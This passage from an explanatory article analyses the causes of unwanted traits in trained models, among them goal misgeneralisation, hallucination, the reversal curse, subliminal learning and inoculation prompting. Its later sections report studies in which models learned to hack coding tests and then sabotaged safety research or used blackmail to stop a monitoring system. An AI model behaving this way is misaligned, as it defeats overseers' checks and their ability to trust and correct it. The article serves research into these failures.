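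This is compatible with an architectural origin, since softmax created the problem and training produced a solution. The sink therefore also has an adaptive explanation, in that it lowers the loss. It needn't be an exaptation, because it may have developed during training for the job it now does. Its usefulness depends on the rest of the design. A model with gates can do without the sink because it has another way to limit mixing. In a test on inputs of 128,000 tokens, longer than those in training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cautions that these results come from a model with 15 billion parameters and may not hold for the larger models and longer inputs now in use.

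### Counting letters

Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains that GPT-4o receives the word as "str", "raw" and "berry". The model gets an identifying number for each piece, and the number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the piece contains two r's. The model has to learn that from text in which people spell or discuss words.

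Researchers disagree about how much tokenisation contributes to counting errors. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that it is a key cause, and tests its effect by changing the format of strings so that they are split into different tokens. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors involved letters occurring more than once in a word, and concluded that the main difficulty was counting itself. *CharBench* (2025) likewise found that performance depended more on how many times a letter occurred than on how the word was split.

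Errors on repeated letters don't rule out tokenisation as the cause, since a model that hasn't learned that "berry" has two r's would make this mistake. A more direct test is to change how a word is split into tokens while keeping its letters the same. All these results predate the models of 2026, which may well make fewer errors. A model can get around the problem by writing the letters out separately or running a short program, so tokenisation makes counting harder but not impossible.

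### The initialisation test

The clearest sign of an architectural cause is that a trait appears in untrained networks, whatever their random weights, because neither data nor reward has affected them. The U-shaped influence appears in untrained networks, but attention sinks don't. Random weights produce nearly equal attention, and a sink forms only once the heads have learned a function in training. A trait can therefore be absent before training and still result from the architecture.

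An untrained network produces random tokens, so many behaviours can't appear in it. For these, researchers have to measure something simpler, as Chowdhury did with influence, and show separately that it affects the behaviour. Finding an effect in the untrained network also doesn't prove that the architecture maintains the trait in the finished model. Training could have replaced the original cause with a new one, for instance by rewarding the use of recent text.

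An architectural trait should also tend to persist when developers change the reward or the data, although training can override it, as it did in the retrievers. Persistence when only the reward changes is weak evidence, because the runs usually start from the same base model and so share its pretraining data. Changing the suspected component is more informative. Gu and colleagues could attribute sinks to normalisation because the sinks disappeared when they removed it and returned when they restored it. Such experiments generally require training a new model from scratch, which few groups can afford at the scale of a commercial chatbot. Rescaling attention in a finished model costs much less, but it shows only what sustains the trait, not how it arose.

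## Traits that come from the structure of the data

Yu, Han and Park trained retrievers that came to favour whichever part of a document the training data made useful. Training data can also give a model traits that no developer wanted and no reward favoured. Two features may always occur together, so training never separates them. A fact may appear too rarely for a model to learn it. The text may contain human errors or give a fact in only one order. And a model trained on text that another model wrote can inherit that model's traits, even when readers find no sign of them in the text.

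### Two goals with the same reward

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its developers intended.

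The reward can't explain why the agents preferred the end of the level to the coin, because in training both goals led to the same behaviour and the same 10 points. The preference must come from inductive bias, perhaps because "keep right" is simpler to learn than "find the coin".

An agent that runs to the end of a level also collects some coins by accident, so collecting them doesn't necessarily show even a partial interest in coins. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

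Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Changing just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem, and changing more reduced it further. At 2%, seeking the coin earns only slightly more reward than running to the end. If a coin-seeking agent always gets the coin, and an agent that runs to the end gets 55.5% of the moved ones, their average rewards are 10 and $10 - 0.02 \times 0.445 \times 10 \approx 9.91$. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

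A small difference in reward is not always enough to change what an agent learns. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training. The researchers then varied its position within a region around that corner. The reward now favoured finding the cheese over going to the corner, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

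A third game shows that the reward can contribute to a misplaced goal. The agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. Training had selected for collecting keys, and the agent kept doing it when keys were no longer scarce.

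Different parts of one agent can learn different goals from the same reward. The training method in these experiments uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest predictions when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

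Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a badly specified reward, which can produce similar behaviour. If the reward is badly specified, the unwanted behaviour still scores well in the new setting. In CoinRun it scored badly, because the reward was always for the coin. Developers can use this difference as a simple test if they can compute the original reward in a setting that separates the two goals.

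### Later work on confounded goals

Random sampling may rarely select the levels where two goals call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead selects levels by regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on exactly the levels where the goals differ, so it trains on them more often. In the paper's experiments, this method was more robust against goal misgeneralisation than random sampling, though it didn't prevent misgeneralisation in every case. It can't help if the goals call for the same behaviour on every available level.

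Earlier training can also affect which feature an agent comes to value. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in two stages, on goals defined by pairs of features such as a colour and a shape. When the second goal shared a feature with the first, agents valued the second goal's other feature much less than when the goals shared no features, a difference that a developer could not explain by examining only the second stage.

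The same problem occurs in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A. Every label was correct, but the model learned to choose by position, and its behaviour also shifted on data outside its training set. Shuffling the options would have stopped position from predicting the right answer.

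### Facts that appear only once

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model produces. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday. It gave three different wrong dates, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew.

They argue that base models would make such errors even if every statement in their training text were true. Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Half of the items in a test are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are random errors. A language model can take this test if we count it as accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

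$$\text{share of errors the model writes} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{share of the test it gets wrong} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text they make up.

To see why, suppose the model accepts $k$ errors. Each has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model writes one of them at least $k/|E|$ of the time. Suppose it also rejects valid statements that make up a share $m$ of the training text. It must give rejected statements a total probability within $\delta$ of $m$. Valid statements account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and the rest goes to rejected errors. The model gets a share $\tfrac{1}{2}(k/|E| + m)$ of the test wrong, so adding the probabilities of accepted and rejected errors gives the bound.

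If a model has no information about someone's birthday, for example, it may give each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Since 1/365 is below that, the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. With $\delta = 0$, the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

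A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would have a large calibration error $\delta$ and predict text badly. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small because, whenever it isn't zero, the model can lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. When training hasn't taught the model a particular date, the loss favours spreading probability over the possible dates, and the model produces a falsehood when it generates a wrong one.

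For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, the share of statements whose subject appears only once gives a lower bound on a model's error rate. Suppose a text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, of which 800 concern a few famous people and 200 concern people mentioned only once. If any one of these statements had come last, it would have introduced someone new only if its subject appears nowhere else, which is true of 20% of them. So the next statement should also concern someone new about 20% of the time, and a model asked for that person's birthday can only guess. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), proved a version of this result that did not include prompts or the option of saying "I don't know".

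The exact theorem guarantees less than the 20%. For $N$ statements, it subtracts $\delta$, $2/364$ and $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ from that figure. Without the $\delta$ term, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8% with a million statements, and about 18% with a hundred million. The theorem also assumes that people ask about each person as often as the text mentions them. Users who mostly ask about obscure people would see more errors.

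### Scoring that pays for guesses

Post-training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average. Guessing 1,000 unknown birthdays would earn about 2.7 points and produce about 997 falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

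They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 ($t = 0.5$) | Penalty of 3 ($t = 0.75$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
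| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

"I don't know" scores zero in every column. (The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2 points, but its formula gives 3.)

Hallucination therefore has a statistical origin in pretraining, and on this account an incentive maintains it afterwards. The bound for base models doesn't explain why a finished chatbot hallucinates. Reinforcement learning can make a model's probabilities less accurate, as it did with GPT-4, so $\delta$ may be large. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers could avoid hallucinating by saying "I don't know" to any other question.

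The argument about incentives is plausible but incomplete, because developers can train a model with different scoring from the benchmarks they report. If they use right-or-wrong scoring as the reward, "I don't know" gets the same negative advantage as a false answer whenever another answer in the group is right. Reward models may also discourage hedging, since all five that Fein and colleagues tested preferred wrong answers without a hedge. But Kalai and colleagues describe no training run in which only the scoring changed, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also cite several post-training methods that reduce hallucinations.

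"Why Language Models Hallucinate" lists other limitations of its framework. The framework counts a biography with one false detail the same as a biography with ten, and it leaves out hedging and clarifying questions. It also can't judge an answer whose correctness depends on something the user left unsaid.

If the rarity of facts in the training text contributes to a model's errors, the model should make fewer errors about facts that appear more often. If the way its answers are scored contributes, retraining from the same checkpoint with a penalty for wrong answers should make it say "I don't know" more often, even though it has learned no new facts.

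### Errors copied from people

Models also repeat falsehoods that are common in human writing, such as popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In this case, predicting the false statement itself lowers the loss, because the training text contains it. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some of these errors.

A copied error should behave differently from a guess about a rare fact. More training text repeating a misconception should make a base model more likely to state it, while more text giving a person's real birthday should make a wrong date less likely. When asked the same question many times, a base model that has learned a misconception should keep giving the same wrong answer, whereas guesses vary, as DeepSeek-V3's three dates did. Repeated questioning is less reliable after post-training, which can make a model repeat one guess.

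### Facts learned in one direction

A model can learn that A is B without learning that B is A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their test, which used sentences about invented celebrities so that the facts could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. Some sentences put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. Models that learned a fact in one order could not generalise to the other.

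Training on this sentence raises the probability of the film given the director, $p(B \mid A)$. By Bayes' rule, fully consistent beliefs would then also give a higher $p(A \mid B)$, but no term in the loss requires this, so the failure is possible. Reward can't be the original cause, because the failure already appears in training without reward.

Both the data and the training objective contribute to the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM models, which learn to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, are less prone to it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) changed the data by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, while leaving names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than models trained the ordinary way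 with the same amount of computation.

Golovneva and colleagues explain why the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. Most facts are rare, so many appear in only one order. If the order were random each time, a fact mentioned twice would have a 50% chance of appearing in only one order, but for a fact mentioned ten times the chance would be 0.2%. The reversal curse should therefore affect obscure facts most. These studies are two or three years old and don't show how much of the problem remains in current models. Methods such as reverse training can reduce it, so it isn't an inherent limit of language models.

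### Traits inherited from another model

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. The trait may be visible in the text, as goblins were in OpenAI's fine-tuning data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that traits can also pass through text that never mentions them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes the experiment, which later appeared in Nature. A teacher that favoured owls continued sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them then named the owl as its favourite animal. Students were also more likely to give malicious answers if their teacher did. The effect depended on the two models being very similar, for example by sharing a base model.

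Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this happens. Suppose training has moved the teacher a short distance from the shared starting weights, $\theta_0$, to $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which the outputs on the number prompts change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. If the loss is the squared difference, one step of gradient descent moves the student in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$, and the overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

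$$\Delta \cdot J^\top J\Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

So the student's first step can't go against the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If a gradient step increased the teacher's preference for owls, a small enough step by the student will also increase the student's preference for owls or leave it the same.

A model with two weights illustrates this. Suppose its output on number prompts is $w_1 + w_2$ and its liking for owls is $w_2$. The teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and training moves the teacher to (0, 1), which makes its number output 1. Gradient descent on that output takes the student to (0.5, 0.5), which matches the teacher's numbers and gives it half the teacher's liking for owls. The weights (1, 0) would also have matched the numbers, without any liking for owls. If the student had a different base model, whose number output was $w_1 - w_2$, the same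 training data would take it to (0.5, −0.5), and it would dislike owls.

The theorem covers only one step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that it guarantees nothing about later steps once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined full training runs with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned to copy only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student still recognised 55% of real digits, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

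Kitkana and Arora also measured how closely the updates that copied the extra outputs aligned with the direction that improves digit recognition. On average the two directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive in 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the overlap from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. A very weak but consistent overlap was therefore enough to transfer the skill.

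In many language-model experiments, the teacher is the student model with a system prompt telling it to love owls. Its weights don't change, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such a prompt has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference transferred. The vector helps the student predict the numbers, and the liking for owls comes with it, so in Sober's terms there is selection *for* the vector but only selection *of* the liking.

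This explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the more strongly an animal's vector changed the original model's preferences, the more students tended to come to prefer that animal (rank correlation 0.75). Under this explanation, transfer requires a shared base model because different models represent the same animal with different vectors.

### Whether the filtering was complete

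The policy researcher Merve Hickok told Scientific American that she suspected the filtering was incomplete. Because people associate some numbers with particular meanings, references related to the teacher's trait might have remained in the data. Cloud and colleagues had removed known cases such as 666 and 911. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers could not identify which ones went with a trait better than chance.

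Further evidence counts against hidden references as the explanation for the number experiments. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the effect. A reference that depended on particular numbers would generally survive shuffling. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested transfer through paraphrases that were strictly checked for preserving the original meaning. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

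However, readers may miss information that is in the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt that made a set of numbers most probable under the original model. In theory this is the prompt the teacher had, because any other prompt adds a positive KL divergence to the average loss. Their approximate search identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The trait could therefore be recovered from the numbers, but only by using the model that generated them. The search sometimes succeeded even when students had not picked up the trait.

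Hickok's suspicion seems correct for a related effect called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of continuing number sequences. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models can often find subtle traces of the teacher's preference in the filtered answers. Researchers have proposed that these traces explain why phantom transfer works between different base models. With numbers alone, Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between base models.

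To attribute a trait to a teacher, researchers need a control student trained on data that the same model generated with a neutral prompt. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) included such controls and found subliminal learning in eight new fine-tuning tasks. As a second check, researchers can train a student from a different base model on the teacher's data. If that student shows the trait just as strongly, the data's readable content is the more likely cause.

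### The effect of the training method

Whether a student inherits a trait also depends on how it is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. The rank of these additions limits how many independent directions they can change the weights in. They found that transfer was strongest at medium ranks and absent when they trained all the weights. The transferred preference also largely disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training.

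Feng and colleagues dispute the result about rank. They tuned the step size separately for each rank and found that transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell almost steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student trained with rank-1 LoRA named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. More examples also strengthened transfer, as did penalties on large changes, so the effect isn't limited to LoRA.

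This result is surprising because developers use such limits to keep fine-tuning from changing unrelated behaviour. Feng and colleagues suggest that the limits favour simple solutions and the simplest way to imitate the numbers may be to adopt the teacher's preference. A student that can change all its weights could fit the same numbers in more complicated ways that don't change its animal preferences.

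## Experiments that tell the causes apart

Researchers can narrow down the causes of a trait by retraining the model with one thing changed at a time and comparing the full set of results with what each cause would produce. A single result doesn't settle where the trait came from, because one change to training can affect several causes. For example, whether a student model picks up its teacher's preference for cats can depend on how many of the student's weights the developers train, but that result alone doesn't identify the cause.

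### What each cause predicts

The table shows what to expect if researchers retrain a model with one change, assuming a single cause produced its unwanted trait. The credit-assignment column covers useless habits that spread because they happened to accompany success. The algorithm column covers biases in the update rule, and the simplicity column covers a choice between solutions that score equally well in training.

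| Change to training | Reward | Credit assignment | Algorithm | Simplicity | Architecture | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the reward's dependence on the trait | Disappears | Varies by run | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Randomise the reward | Disappears | Varies by run | May stay | Disappears, as the model learns neither solution | Stays | Stays |
| Reverse the dependence | Falls below its starting level | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | May stay | Weakens |
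| Change the update rule | Stays | Rarer if credit is more precise | Disappears | May change | Stays | Stays |
| Change the optimiser | Stays | Varies by run | Usually stays | May change | Stays | Stays |
| Change the architecture | Stays | Varies by run | Stays | May change | Disappears | Usually stays |
| Change the data | Usually stays | Varies by run | May change | Disappears if the new data separate the solutions | Usually stays | Disappears |
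| Change only the seed | Stays | Varies by run | Stays on average | Usually stays | Stays | Stays |

A habit that spread by luck may not appear in a second run, whatever the researchers changed. If they train only once with each setting, they will probably attribute the habit's disappearance to their change. They should therefore start with several runs that differ only in the random seed.

Penalizing the trait is a poor test of whether the reward caused it, because a strong enough penalty weakens almost any trait the model can avoid. A better test is to change the reward so that it no longer depends on the trait. If the trait then disappears in every run, the reward is the only cause in the table that fits.

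Some entries are only tendencies. A reward multiplies the odds of a trait, so it has little effect on one that the model almost never produces. New data that make a trait rare at the start can therefore suppress it even if the reward caused it to spread.

### Changing only the reward

To stop a reward from depending on a trait, the scoring program can score two versions of each answer, one with the trait and one without, and give the average to whichever version the model wrote. If an answer scores 0.7 with a list and 0.6 without, both versions get 0.65, so adding a list no longer raises the score. Researchers then train from the same checkpoint, once with the original reward and once with the averaged one, keeping the prompts, update rule, KL penalty and number of steps the same, and compare how often the trait appears. A regression of the reward on several traits takes much less compute,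 but it can only suggest which traits to test this way.

The comparison is fair only if the trait is the sole difference between the two versions of an answer, and rewriting rarely achieves that. GRPO adds a less obvious problem because it usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the trait accounts for half of the variance in reward and is unrelated to the other half, removing its effect shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.4, so GRPO enlarges the remaining differences by the same factor. The second run then optimises everything else harder. Researchers can detect this by comparing the two runs at equal distances from the starting policy as well as after equal numbers of steps.

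Random rewards require no rewriting, but they remove information about everything else as well as the trait. A habit that develops only as a model gets better at its task would also disappear, because the model would no longer improve.

### Changing the algorithm, the architecture or the data

A new update rule or optimiser usually needs its own step size, and the effect of a badly chosen step size can be mistaken for an effect of the method, as may have happened in the dispute over LoRA rank and subliminal learning. A new architecture may make the network better or worse at everything. The best safeguard is to restore the old component and check that the trait comes back, as attention sinks did.

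Experiments that remove training data need a matched replacement, since deleting examples also shortens training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became broadly misaligned, although nothing in the answers was harmful. The matched replacement, answers to the same kind of question that expressed popular tastes, had no such effect, so the format and the subject can't have been responsible.

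Questions about data also come in two versions, which Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that researchers often confuse. The first asks what would happen if someone removed certain examples, reshuffled the rest and retrained. The second asks how those examples affected this particular model, given the order in which they appeared in training. The answers can differ because examples near the end of training have more influence on the finished model. A batch of goblin-filled answers might have had a large effect late in one run but have little effect on average over many shuffles. A developer needs the average to decide how to clean the data for the next model, but needs to know about the actual run to explain the current one.

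The effect of the order of training data was hard to establish even in a simple case. Biderman and colleagues, who developed the Pythia family of open language models, predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text it met later in training. They report that the first experiments found no effect of order, but that later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. So a single negative result from a data experiment may reflect the method rather than the absence of an effect.

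### The same reward under different instructions

A model is reward hacking when it earns its reward through an exploit instead of doing the task. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack coding environments also misbehaved in other settings. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) lists sabotage of safety research and reasoning about harmful goals among the results. One remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried also tests the cause. During training, they kept rewarding hacking but told the model in a system prompt that hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but it did not go on to misbehave more broadly.

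So rewarding hacking was not enough to produce the broader misbehaviour, which also depended on what the instructions implied about hacking. Similarly, training a model on insecure code caused little broader misbehaviour when the user in the training examples had requested the code for a security course.

Researchers call the method inoculation prompting. Two papers with that title introduced it in October 2025. Both used fine-tuning, which lets researchers keep the training answers identical and change only the instruction. In one, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its result. When the training prompts explicitly asked for such code, the model hacked less in later tests without that request and wrote correct solutions more often. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write code in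 C#, worked much worse.

Tan and colleagues used the method to separate two traits that always occurred together. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompts, the model later answered ordinary questions in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. The gradient of the loss fits this explanation. If $p$ is the probability of the correct next token and $z$ is its logit, then

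$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

If the model would start an answer with a given Spanish word 1% of the time without the instruction and 98% of the time with it, the push on the word's logit falls from 0.99 to 0.02, making it about fifty times smaller. Wichers and colleagues found supporting evidence in four of their five cases, where instructions that elicited a behaviour more strongly before training also tended to prevent it better afterwards (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90). Anthropic's summary of their work adds that training for more epochs sometimes reduced this preventive effect, which could be because a small push had longer to accumulate.

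Reinforcement learning is a less clean test, because the model writes its own answers. Telling it that hacking is acceptable can make it hack sooner, so runs with and without that instruction no longer learn from the same answers. Jose and Stastny still reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with wrong test cases and hints about how to pass them by cheating, and trained it five times in each condition. Misalignment rose when hacking began, but did not rise in runs that never learned to hack. Inoculated models that hacked had about the same misalignment scores as models that never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny also trained control models in a version with the exploits closed. But closing an exploit removes an easy source of reward, so it may change how much a model learns as well as what it learns.

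*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), another replication, used open models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and was less successful. According to a summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models hacked consistently but did not consistently become misaligned. On average, the prompt that asked the model to hack led to the most misalignment. When a reader pointed out that most rates were low and the error bars were fairly wide, Golechha and colleagues agreed that this made it hard to say much about inoculation.

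### Cured or only confined

Inoculation results also call for caution because the model is trained with a fixed instruction and tested without it, so it might have learned to show the trait only when that instruction is present. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can have this effect. Rewording the prompt across training examples reduced the effect but also brought back more of the unwanted trait.

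Placebo prompts measure how much of the benefit comes from having any fixed prompt. Tan and colleagues wrote one that closely resembled a working prompt but left out the part about errors in the code, and it did not prevent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt reduced misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and that such prompts did better than placebos. Some of the protection remained even when the test included the prompt, whereas the trait should have come back if the models had merely confined it to that prompt.

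These controls make it likely that the meaning of the instruction matters, but they don't show that the trait is gone. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but badly when a system prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if its meaning was the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced this hidden misalignment without eliminating it.

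Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model the message before reinforcement learning instead of during it, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model's answers about hacking were favourable, even under hostile questioning. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models that learned to hack without this training, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in individual runs against 0.25 to 0.36. Part of the gap already existed before reinforcement learning, on a test where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. A gap remained when the researchers excluded this test. A model's favourable answers about hacking therefore do not reliably predict how learning to hack will affect it.

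### Changing only the seed

A seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds have the same reward, algorithm, architecture and training data. If a trait appears in only one of them, the shared factors may have made it possible, but the random choices determined whether it appeared.

In 2019, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples differed between runs. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. On questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Evidently, more than one way of judging sentences fit the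 training data, and the one a model learned depended on chance.

Newer sets of models make the same comparison possible for pretraining. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes how Fehlauer and colleagues studied the PolyPythias, open language models trained from several different seeds. They compared the predictions of different seeds at successive checkpoints. The models quickly became alike, then diverged, and finally became more alike again, although the smaller ones converged this second time more slowly or hardly at all. In Trott's own measurements, seeds of larger models also agreed more closely than seeds of smaller ones. A trait that looks accidental in a small model, or halfway through training, may therefore appear in every large model by the end of training.

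Trott says that the PolyPythias all trained on the same data in the same order. This is worth checking in any seed study, because a seed often sets both the starting weights and the data order, and a difference between runs could then come from either.

The number of runs matters more than the number of answers from each run, since all of a model's answers depend on the same accidents of training. If a trait is equally likely to drift up or down in each run, it will rise in five out of five runs one time in 32. Jose and Stastny compared four runs with their invented documents to five without, and each of the four scored higher than all of the five. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so if the documents had no effect, the probability of this result would be 1/126, or about 0.008. That is the lowest probability this test can give for nine runs divided this way,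 however many questions each model answers.

### Untrained networks as controls

Researchers can also use the initialisation test for architectural traits to check their tools for examining a network, such as the sparse autoencoder, which Wang and colleagues used to find persona features in GPT-4o. Researchers often judge such features by having a language model describe what each one responds to, then testing how well the description predicts where the feature is active. A high score is supposed to indicate that the feature represents something meaningful.

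Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters and to random versions of them. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens. The third was the network before training. Features from the random networks often scored about as well as those from the trained ones, particularly with the larger models.

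In another test, a trained network received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared. The network's features scored close to chance. The high scores in the random networks therefore seem to depend on structure in the text, which a network can preserve without having learned anything.

Training did change the features in a way the scores didn't capture. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models most features responded to one token or a few at every depth. A measure that can't separate trained networks from random ones may be the wrong measure. The persona features have better support, because adjusting them changed how the model behaved.

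The choice of random weights matters too. Training changes both the size and the arrangement of weights, so comparing a trained model with its starting network can't separate the two effects. In the experiment by Heap and colleagues, randomized versions that kept the trained weights' mean and variance resembled the trained model more closely than the starting network did.

### Dating a trait

Biderman and colleagues distinguish why a model gave a certain output from why it developed the behaviour. Answering the second question requires a record of how the behaviour changed during training. Measuring a trait at successive checkpoints shows when it became visible. Researchers can also branch the training run by going back to a checkpoint, changing a suspected cause, and training from there to the end, which can show what produced the trait.

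Suppose 30% of a finished model's answers contain a pointless apology. The rate drops to 5% if the suspected reward is removed from the start of training, 7% if it is removed from step 200 onwards, and 29% if it is removed from step 400. The reward therefore caused most of the increase in apologies between steps 200 and 400, and afterwards they persisted without it. If the rate had instead fallen to 5% no matter when the researchers removed the reward, the reward would have been maintaining the apologies too.

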